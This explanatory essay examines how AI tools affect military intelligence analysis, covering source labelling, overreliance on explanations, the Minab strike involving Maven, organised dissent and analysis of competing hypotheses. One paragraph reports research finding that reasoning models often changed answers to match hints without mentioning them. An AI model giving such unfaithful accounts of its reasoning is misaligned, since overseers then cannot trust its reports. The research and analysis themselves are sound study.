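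Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but it fits the commanders less well because they trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be wary of machines would not have helped, since they had no reason to apply it.

A label reading "AI-assisted" would have given them one, but it is too broad to stay useful. It would apply equally to a report that AI had only spell-checked and to one whose central claim came from a chatbot, so it would soon become a blanket warning, like a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The label has to name the step that the AI performed, for example "an AI model identified the cargo, and no analyst has confirmed this".

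### What the US standards require

Directive 203, the US rules on analysis that also set the probability scale, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Relevant factors include how accurate, complete and old the information is, whether the source had access to the facts, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the reader.

Another standard requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. Information is what the sources reported. An assumption is something the analyst takes for granted to frame the argument or fill a gap. A judgment is a conclusion the analyst draws from information and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were false.

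Here is how a report on a ship might look under those rules. The details are invented, because the real cargo is unknown.

> Information: The manifest lists 40 industrial pumps. In an intercepted call, a port official mentions a "special delivery" on this ship.
>
> Assumption: The official was talking about the pumps.
>
> Judgment: The pumps may be meant for a nuclear programme. An AI model suggested this link, and no analyst has confirmed it.

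A commander who reads this can see that nothing in the evidence mentions nuclear components, and that the case depends on one guess about a phone call. A one-sentence summary ("Intercepts and shipping records indicate that the vessel is carrying nuclear components") leaves out both facts. It could also pass a casual source check, since the intercept and the manifest both exist.

The US intelligence agencies also have a standard for citing public and commercial information, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which covers AI-generated material. Unlike an intercept, which is evidence about the ship, an AI's output is an interpretation of evidence held elsewhere, so the reader needs references to both the output and that evidence. A useful record of the output would include the model and version, the question, the files the AI could search, the date, and what a person checked afterwards.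 The reference to the evidence would point to the line in the manifest or the passage in the intercept.

Rules of this kind work only if every office applies them. CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and the intelligence agencies. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports, also citing CNN, that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. A commander may therefore receive two reports that look identical, one from an office that checks every AI finding and one from an office that checks none. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

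### Can language models meet these standards?

Existing tests cover parts of the standards. For example, in MA-Bench's military planning tests, models sometimes treated an unconfirmed report as fact, which breaks the rule to separate information from judgment.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the answers of four AI search engines against the sources cited. The cited sources fully supported about 52% of the sentences in the answers, and about 75% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have worse citations.

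Those search engines are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still a good one for a headquarters to copy. An officer can take a hundred sentences from the system's recent reports, open each cited source, and count how many of the sentences are supported by their sources. The officer should separately count the sentences that present an inference as a reported fact, because a model can do this even when every document it cites is real.

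Precision and recall don't detect evidence that a report leaves out. The system on the border might support its estimate of a 70% chance of attack with three accurate citations, all to reports of armour moving forward, and omit the notice of an exercise. It would still score perfectly on both measures. To catch the omission, someone has to search the file for evidence against the conclusion and check whether the report mentions it.

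An AI's account of its own reasoning may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and identified cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention such hints more often, but a staff officer who reads that the system gave fuel deliveries the most weight should not assume that it did.

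Whether the cited evidence influenced the model may not matter much for the decision at hand. If the fuel deliveries are real and do indicate an attack, they are evidence either way. It matters more when a staff wants to predict the system's next mistake. If the estimate came from a phrase in the commander's question, the staff can't learn that from a correct list of fuel deliveries.

### Why explanations persuade people of wrong answers

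In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Participants classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same effect could explain why more detailed information removed the Israeli personnel's preference for human sources over AI.

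The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an explanation raises acceptance by 10 percentage points for right and wrong advice alike. If the AI is right in a share *r* of the disagreements, the person's accuracy on them changes by

10 × (*r* − (1 − *r*)) = 10 × (2*r* − 1) points

An explanation can make a commander trust the AI more without helping the commander judge whether the AI deserves it. Accuracy then rises by 6 points if the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, but falls by 4 points if it is right in 30%.

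Language models make this worse because they can write a plausible case for almost anything. If a system is right 70% of the time, and gives convincing reasons for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to only about 71%. A reader who becomes much more certain after reading one has therefore mistaken good writing for evidence.

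### When checking is cheap

Explanations do help in some experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it. If reading the explanation took as much work as solving the problem, they would accept the answer without doing either.

In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, people who saw the AI's route highlighted accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its answer, since following a line is much easier than solving a large maze. In easy mazes the route made no clear difference, because people could find the exit quickly without it. Explanations that were harder to read did less to stop people from accepting wrong answers. People also relied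 less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

Quoting sources beside claims can save headquarters staff a lot of effort. Suppose a report contains thirty factual claims, three of them false, and an officer has an hour to check it. If finding each source takes ten minutes, the officer can check six claims and will catch an average of 0.6 errors. If the relevant line of each source is beside the claim and takes a minute to read, the officer can check all thirty in half an hour.

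This works for claims that a document or picture can settle. A photograph can confirm that field hospitals have moved forward, and the manifest can show what the ship's owners declared. No document about the border settles whether the neighbour's government intends to attack, and commanders can't check an explanation of that estimate the way they could check a route through a maze. The system can still make the supporting facts easy to check and label the step from those facts to the government's intentions as a judgment.

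Two experiments from 2025 tested citations, and their results seem to conflict. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong responses, as Bansal and colleagues had found, but sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

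Both results can be true, because the first study measured whether people followed the answers and the second measured how much they said they trusted them. A citation gives readers a way to find an error, but it also makes the answer look better supported to anyone who doesn't open it. People who checked the citations may have trusted the answers less because of what they found, or suspicious people may have been more likely to check. In a commander's brief, it is safer to print the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim than to give only a reference number, which the commander would have to look up.

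Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong responses when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without opening the sources, but software that tidies up reports may remove it. If one paragraph puts the ship's last port in China and another puts it in Oman, an editing tool may choose one and delete the other, leaving the reader without that warning. The tool should flag the conflict and leave both versions in place.

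Showing conflicts can also cause errors. Intelligence is often inconsistent because sources are partial or mistaken, and a commander who dismisses every report with a contradiction will reject some sound warnings. Each conflict should therefore have a note on whether it affects the conclusion. For example, a conflict over which port the ship last visited probably doesn't matter if inspectors have opened the containers.

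### The Minab strike and the change to Maven

Sources need checking even when an AI has invented nothing, because a genuine record can be out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. *Beyond Targeting*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that an Army corps had earlier shown that 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

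EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarise what investigators and journalists have reported, much of it from Bloomberg. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October, so the claims about Maven have much weaker support than those about the strike itself.

| Claim | Who makes it |
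|---|---|
| A US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children | A UN fact-finding mission. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but the admiral in charge testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack |
| Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed people involved in the internal review, speaking to Bloomberg |
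| Maven included the site among its recommended targets | The same unnamed people |
| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same unnamed people |
| A human made the final decision to strike this site | Retired general David Petraeus, who was giving his own assessment. The Pentagon says in general that human commanders decide on strikes |

CNN's sources similarly said, according to Military Times, that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Whether a person verified the target became a central question for the inquiries. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note identifying one target as a school. If so, the right information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

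None of this shows that AI caused the error, since a human analyst working from the same record could have recommended the same building. The former officials in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought that the AI systems had largely worked as designed, and that their users may have been unable to keep up. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams worked in parallel, and they may have prepared some targets long before. Still, if 1% of the records were out of date, a list of 1,000 would contain ten wrong targets, and the staff would have had little time to find them.

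Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Better software might not have made up for their absence, because a specialist could have looked for signs of a school that no database recorded.

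Directive 203 lists the age of information among the things a reader should know about a source. The label "Revolutionary Guard facility" reads as current, but "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, last confirmed eight years ago" (an invented figure) would prompt the reader to check again. Adding the date takes one line, and it would help whether a person or a machine had proposed the target.

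After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the company behind the software, made dozens of changes to the system. According to the Yeshiva World's summary, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for reviewing targets before a strike.

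The finding about visible contradictions applies to targeting. If a record describes a site as a barracks but recent images show a playground, the system can present the two side by side instead of passing on only the older record. The value of this comparison depends on the second source being independent. Comparing the target list with another copy of the same database will show perfect agreement and may make the staff more confident in an error.

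False alarms also matter. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the new check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The staff would receive about 58 flags and have to examine them all carefully, though only eight, or about one in seven, would mark a wrong target. Two wrong targets would carry no flag, and officers might treat the absence of a flag as clearance. The published accounts do not give the system's actual error rates.

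Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees a flag, confirms that the building is a school and removes it from one target list, the old entry remains in the database, and another headquarters may use it the next day. Someone has to be responsible for correcting the record, with the authority to change it and a deadline for doing so. Until then, the warning should appear with the record in every system that uses it.

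## Does organised dissent prevent early agreement?

A warning beside an old record helps only if someone is willing to act on it after everyone else in the headquarters has decided. In the border example, the system's estimate of a 70% chance of attack may reach the intelligence, planning and supply officers within the same hour. By the time they meet, each is already working on the assumption that an attack is coming. An officer who thinks the mobilisation is an exercise then has to contradict several colleagues as well as the system's estimate.

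Governments and armed forces have tried four ways of making it easier to object. An agency can add a dissenting note to a joint estimate. A dissent channel gives a person or office a protected route to the decision-maker. A devil's advocate must argue against the prevailing view, whatever they personally believe. Competing teams answer the same question separately.

### Dissenting notes in the 2002 Iraq estimate

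In October 2002, days before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the US intelligence agencies wrongly judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Two departments had objected to parts of the nuclear case, as Jackson recounts in FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*. The Energy Department's experts thought some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were more likely for rockets than for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

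Few members of Congress read these objections. Aides who guarded the classified text said that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. In a later newspaper survey, 22 senators said they had read the whole report, but Jackson suspects this number is too high because senators would have been embarrassed to admit they hadn't. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, said that reading all 92 pages, with their dissents and conditions, led him to vote against the war.

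The public learned very little about the objections. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version left out the departments' dissents and used phrases such as "most analysts assess", which hid that whole agencies disagreed. It gave a reason why "some" analysts disagreed only once. The agencies also removed caveats, including their admission in the classified section on chemical weapons that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's stockpile. A Senate committee cited that passage, among others, when it criticised the changes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

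But President George W. Bush did receive a short summary which mentioned the disagreement about the tubes, National Journal (2006) reported. Jackson also doubts that more readers would have changed many votes, since even the State Department saw signs of a limited nuclear effort. Its main objections were about nuclear weapons, so a senator who accepted them all could still have voted for war over the chemical and biological ones. The dissenters shared the assumption that Iraq had those weapons, so their note couldn't correct it.

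If an intelligence officer puts the chance of attack at 25%, the border commander's brief should show that figure and the main reason for it directly under the system's 70%. Anyone who shortens the brief should keep both. Keeping them matters more when a language model writes the summary, because it may cut a minority view as a detail.

### Dissent channels

Since 1971, US diplomats have had a Dissent Channel for sending objections to the State Department's leaders, and they can expect a reply. In April of that year, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent a protest by 20 officials against US silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Richard Nixon did not change his policy, and Blood lost his post. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left. Secretary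 of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read the message and answered it. The government fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

Those messages got senior people's attention, which is all a channel can guarantee. A channel also depends on people being willing to use it. Israel's military intelligence directorate lets any analyst write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department's conclusions. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) reports that senior officers do not criticise analysts for writing these memos, but that analysts seldom write them. Kuperwasser, who ran the directorate's research division until 2006, suggests this may be because the official assessments already include the analysts' views.

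Fear may be another reason organised dissent fails. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) examines the months before Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Border sentries repeatedly reported people studying the fence and digging near it. A senior commander threatened one sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". A written right to dissent does little for a junior soldier who expects that response.

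### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's military intelligence also has a devil's advocate unit, which it created after failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Kuperwasser writes that the analysts respected the unit's experienced officers, whose papers went straight to the head of the directorate and all major decision-makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expected.

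By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. But its head warned four times in late September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He gave these warnings in two papers sent to senior military and political leaders and in two talks at intelligence meetings. He argued that Hamas felt threatened by Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and by the recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority.

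This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, and a warning of "confrontation" is less specific than a warning of invasion. Even so, the unit did what its founders wanted, with no apparent effect. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, argues that groupthink and contempt for the enemy returned even though Israel had studied the 1973 failure for decades. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of extra staff would have persuaded the leaders.

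The unit's position also makes its work difficult. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book on the unit by three writers with intelligence experience. They write that criticism strains the unit's relations with the analysts, and that the critics sometimes miss details because they know less about the subject. They judge the unit more effective when the head of military intelligence trusts the person who runs it, so the unit depends on the goodwill of the officer whose organisation it criticises.

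The book's motto is that a culture of criticism requires an institution for criticism. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues nearly the opposite, that agencies should train all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few appointed contrarians. The events of 2023 fit both views, since the unit had very few staff and the analysts around it had little training in questioning assumptions.

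### Assigned and sincere dissent

The 1973 war also led William Colby, the director of the CIA, to seek a permanent way to challenge agreed judgments. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, found no record that Colby acted on the resulting proposal. Most of the officials the planners interviewed had opposed it. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows the dissent is an act. One asked what analysts could do with the advocate's conclusion except tell policymakers to worry about it.

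These officials had an interest in the outcome, because a devil's advocate would have challenged their offices. The planners noted that the managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have any effect. But experiments give some support to the complaint about acting.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a plan than when they received only an expert's recommendation. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that groups facing someone who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups facing any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In related work, they found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

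These findings are compatible. An assigned critic is better than none, but a sincere one is better still. The experiments can't show how a staff would react to the same critic after a year of contrary papers, because they were short and the participants had no careers at stake.

Part of the difference may be quite rational. Suppose the agreed view is wrong in one case in ten. An officer who objects only when convinced does so in 60% of the cases where the view is wrong and in 10% of those where it is right. The chance that the view is wrong, given an objection, is then

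(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

A devil's advocate objects every time, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 10%. Only the content of the argument can raise it, and a busy leader may not read the argument. This could be one reason the Israeli warnings had so little effect, even though the officer apparently believed them.

Calling someone a devil's advocate can also weaken a sincere objection. President Lyndon Johnson used the label for George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation in Vietnam. Ball later wrote that it gave the administration a way to explain to outsiders why he was arguing against escalation. A commander who thanks an officer for "playing devil's advocate" may similarly lead the rest of the staff to take the officer's objection less seriously.

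The proposal to Colby sensibly limited devil's advocates to papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. That would include an estimate that could lead a commander to send two brigades to a border, but not a routine supply forecast.

### Team B and multiple advocacy

In 1976, advisers to President Gerald Ford thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and persuaded the agency to let outside experts compete with its analysts. Marchio counts three such contests. The teams on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively and without publicity. The third contest, which people usually mean by "Team B", was about Soviet objectives. Its outside team, under the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic against the CIA's analysts, which was soon leaked.

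Many of Team B's conclusions were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number the Soviets built. When the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one already. By that reasoning, finding nothing could not count against the theory. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates had also overstated the growth of Soviet forces, so Team B had pushed in the wrong direction.

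The other two contests may have gone better because of the questions they addressed. Engineers can argue about a missile's accuracy from test data, but data on Soviet aims left much more room for prior beliefs. The choice of members also mattered. A later presidential commission wanted intelligence agencies to have contrarian teams, but criticised Team B because such teams should not argue only for a harder line. In the border example, a team told to challenge the 70% might consider only whether the true figure is 90%, so the staff should also ask for the best case for a lower figure.

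In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a fairer form of competition, in which a leader hears from officials who really hold the competing views. George thought this would work only if no side had a large advantage in information, staff, influence or bargaining skill, the leader helped oversee the debate, and there was enough time. A "custodian", such as the president's national security adviser, would strengthen a weak side or bring in a missing one, but would not argue for a policy, since that would make it hard to be fair.

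AI can upset the balance George wanted. If the planning staff has a system that produces a detailed case for reinforcement in minutes, and the officer who suspects an exercise has only handwritten notes and an afternoon to prepare, the commander will probably see a much better developed argument for reinforcement than for an exercise. A chief of staff acting as custodian could give that officer the same software, access to the same file and an assistant. This would take time, and it would not help if both sides shared a false assumption, as the agencies did about Iraq's chemical weapons.

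### AI devil's advocates

A language model can argue the opposing case at any time, so no officer has to risk their career by dissenting. Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues tested this kind of devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with recommendations from one AI model, while a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without much extra work. A headquarters could therefore direct the criticism at the 70% figure before the staff has a majority view to defend.

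An AI critic may also help people who are afraid to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that with an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. The researchers hypothesise that moderate criticism improves decisions, while constant criticism tires people until they stop using the tool.

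These tools disagree because someone told them to, so their objections, like those of any devil's advocate, are not evidence that the group is wrong. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose between applicants, and the model was told to identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for it in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. A model with those instructions will find something to say for the rival even when the favourite is clearly better.

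*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a way to pass on sincere dissent. The person in the minority privately sends counterarguments to the AI, which works them into its own messages so that nobody knows who made them. This could have protected the Israeli sentry. But it also makes a sincere objection look like an assigned one, which may weaken it considerably, and it hides from the commander that the objection came from a human witness. It would be better to label the objection "an officer who has seen the file disagrees" and withhold the name.

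### When several AI models agree

A model can also disagree without being told to. Suppose the staff gives three models the same file and the same neutral question, and two of them estimate 70% while the third estimates 25%. The third answer is more like sincere dissent because nobody asked for an objection. How informative it is for the commander depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes.

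The table shows how likely three models are to be right when they all agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether ground forces will cross the border within 30 days. Each model is right 70% of the time. The three cases are that the models err independently, that they give identical answers for a shared reason half the time, and that they always give identical answers.

| The three models' answers | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
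|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 37% | 93% |
| Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 74% | 69% | 76% |
| Always identical | 70% | 100% | 70% |

When models share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A commander who sees three matching answers and assumes the models err independently would think the answers 93% reliable, when the true figure in the middle row is 76%.

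A similar calculation applies to numerical estimates. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.8, three models are worth 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15 advisers, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.25.

Models from different companies share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Human officers who have read the same file share errors too, but one of them may know something that isn't in the file, from watching last year's exercise or meeting the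 neighbouring country's generals.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to several AI advisers. The 348 participants, all in Japan, predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and people on their own were right 64% of the time.

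People advised by three AIs judged income correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 71% for those advised by one. Three AIs also helped with the dating question, but made no clear difference to predictions about reoffending. Five AIs were not clearly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, seeing their advice did not improve people's accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people. The AIs had also all learned from the same 500 past cases, so shared errors may have limited the benefit of a larger panel.

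The next table covers the people with three AIs, in cases where the majority of the AIs disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Task | Kept a right answer when the AI majority was wrong: unanimous / split | Switched to the right answer when the AI majority was right: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

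When one AI dissented, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority, but also less willing to accept a right one. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute people's tendency to follow unanimous advice partly to pressure to conform. One participant felt they "had to go along" with the majority. Following a unanimous panel was also partly sensible, since such panels were more often right. The AIs dissented when their reasoning led to different answers, often on harder cases, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a dissent.

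Hiding the dissenting AI would make people follow the majority more often, which might improve their accuracy if the panel is reliable. But the commander would lose a sign that the case is difficult. A staff can show the split and, if it has the record, how often the majority has been right in such cases.

A researcher at the US National Intelligence University proposed in June 2026 that analysts use several AI models together with human judgment, so that the tools don't push everyone towards the same answer. The proposal would also strengthen requirements for human dissent and devil's advocacy. The concern is that analysts who draft with AI may settle on the most common interpretation and have fewer of the discussions in which junior staff learn to argue.

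Nobody has yet tested this proposal on intelligence work. The calculations above suggest that adding models helps only if they err on different questions. A headquarters can check this by giving candidate models the same hundred past exercise questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. It could then choose a slightly weaker second model that makes different mistakes over a stronger one that repeats the first model's mistakes. Giving the models different evidence, such as images to one and intercepts to another, should also reduce shared errors, though each model would then have less evidence.

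When a person or model produces a dissenting assessment, the staff can ask what observation would settle the disagreement. For example, the officer who suspects an exercise might say that the neighbour's artillery would have drawn only training ammunition for one. The commander can then send the next reconnaissance flight over the ammunition depots.

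## Do structured analytic techniques reduce bias?

Structured analytic techniques, such as devil's advocacy, are written step-by-step procedures meant to expose the assumptions and alternatives in an analysis. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which also involves asking which observation would resolve a disagreement. If the staff on the border seems to have settled too quickly on the system's 70%, an officer could ask for an ACH matrix before the commander decides. Intelligence agencies have taught ACH for decades, but in most controlled tests it has not made judgments clearly less biased or more accurate.

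### From optional tool to legal requirement

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, drawing on psychologists' research into how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. ACH is mainly a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence for a favoured explanation.

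Structured analytic techniques were optional for analysts until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a 2004 law reforming US intelligence then made the techniques mandatory, and most training programmes began to teach them. A 2009 US government handbook said that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had proved "highly effective" with large amounts of data, but it cited no evidence.

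In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found that the agencies still did not systematically evaluate the techniques. In RAND's own small comparison, reports that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports. This modestly favours the techniques, but analysts may have chosen them for more open-ended questions, and a report can cover many outcomes and still misjudge which is most likely.

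### A matrix for the mobilisation

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's chapter on the method, describes a procedure with eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish the hypotheses.
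5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis, and treat the one with the fewest as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ones count. The staff's matrix might look like this:

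| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Fear of the commander's manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured brigades move towards the border | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The neighbour gave notice of an exercise a month ago | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Field hospitals and blood supplies move forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Engineers dig trenches and lay mines on their own side | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| An informant says officers have orders to attack | +2 | −2 | −2 |
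| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **−3** | **−3** |

The first row drops out at step 4 because armour near the border fits all three hypotheses. The most useful lesson of the method is that alarming evidence may not help to distinguish between hypotheses. The tanks may be the most alarming item in the file, but an exercise would also involve them.

However, evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses but more likely under one of them. Suppose that armour moves this close to the border before 90% of attacks but in only 30% of exercises. If those are the only two possibilities and the analyst initially put the chance of attack at 10%, seeing the armour should raise it to 25%. An analyst who marks both cells "consistent" and deletes the row loses that information.

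Attack is the most likely hypothesis in this matrix only because of the informant's report. If the staff gives that report half weight, all three hypotheses tie at −2. If it deletes the report, attack becomes the least likely, at −2 against −1 for each of the others. A careful analyst would notice this dependence on one report at step 6. A common software version of ACH lets analysts rate an item's credibility as high, medium or low, but the staff still has to decide how credible an untested informant is.

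Now suppose an ally passes on a second report of orders to attack, which comes from the same informant. If the staff adds it as a new row, attack stays at −2 and the others fall to −5, so attack's narrow lead becomes a wide one without any new evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites an experiment in which ACH users tended to make this mistake, rating two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

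Counting only inconsistencies also favours vague hypotheses. If someone adds a fourth column headed "some other reason", no evidence will contradict it, so it will score 0 and rank first. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can disprove a universal claim but never prove it. A trench does not disprove a plan to attack in the way that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. The matrix also has no place for how often mobilisations lead to war, which is where a forecaster would normally start.

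### A trial with British analysts

The most direct test of ACH on working analysts took place at a UK intelligence organisation. Half of the 50 analysts, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and then used it on a problem. The others used any approach they liked and were trained afterwards. Two papers report results from this one experiment. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) analysed their written reasoning in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

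The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve of the captive's characteristics, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For instance, the captive was under 40, as were 90% of people in two of the tribes and 10% in the other two. If the characteristics are independent, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

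| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve clues | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well clues distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 64% | 100% (of 16 analysts) |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
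| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

The ACH group was more thorough in several ways, but hardly did better than the other group at finding the right tribe. A random guess would have been right 25% of the time. One likely reason is that most of the ACH group ignored the tribes' sizes, and the method gives no guidance on using them. Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

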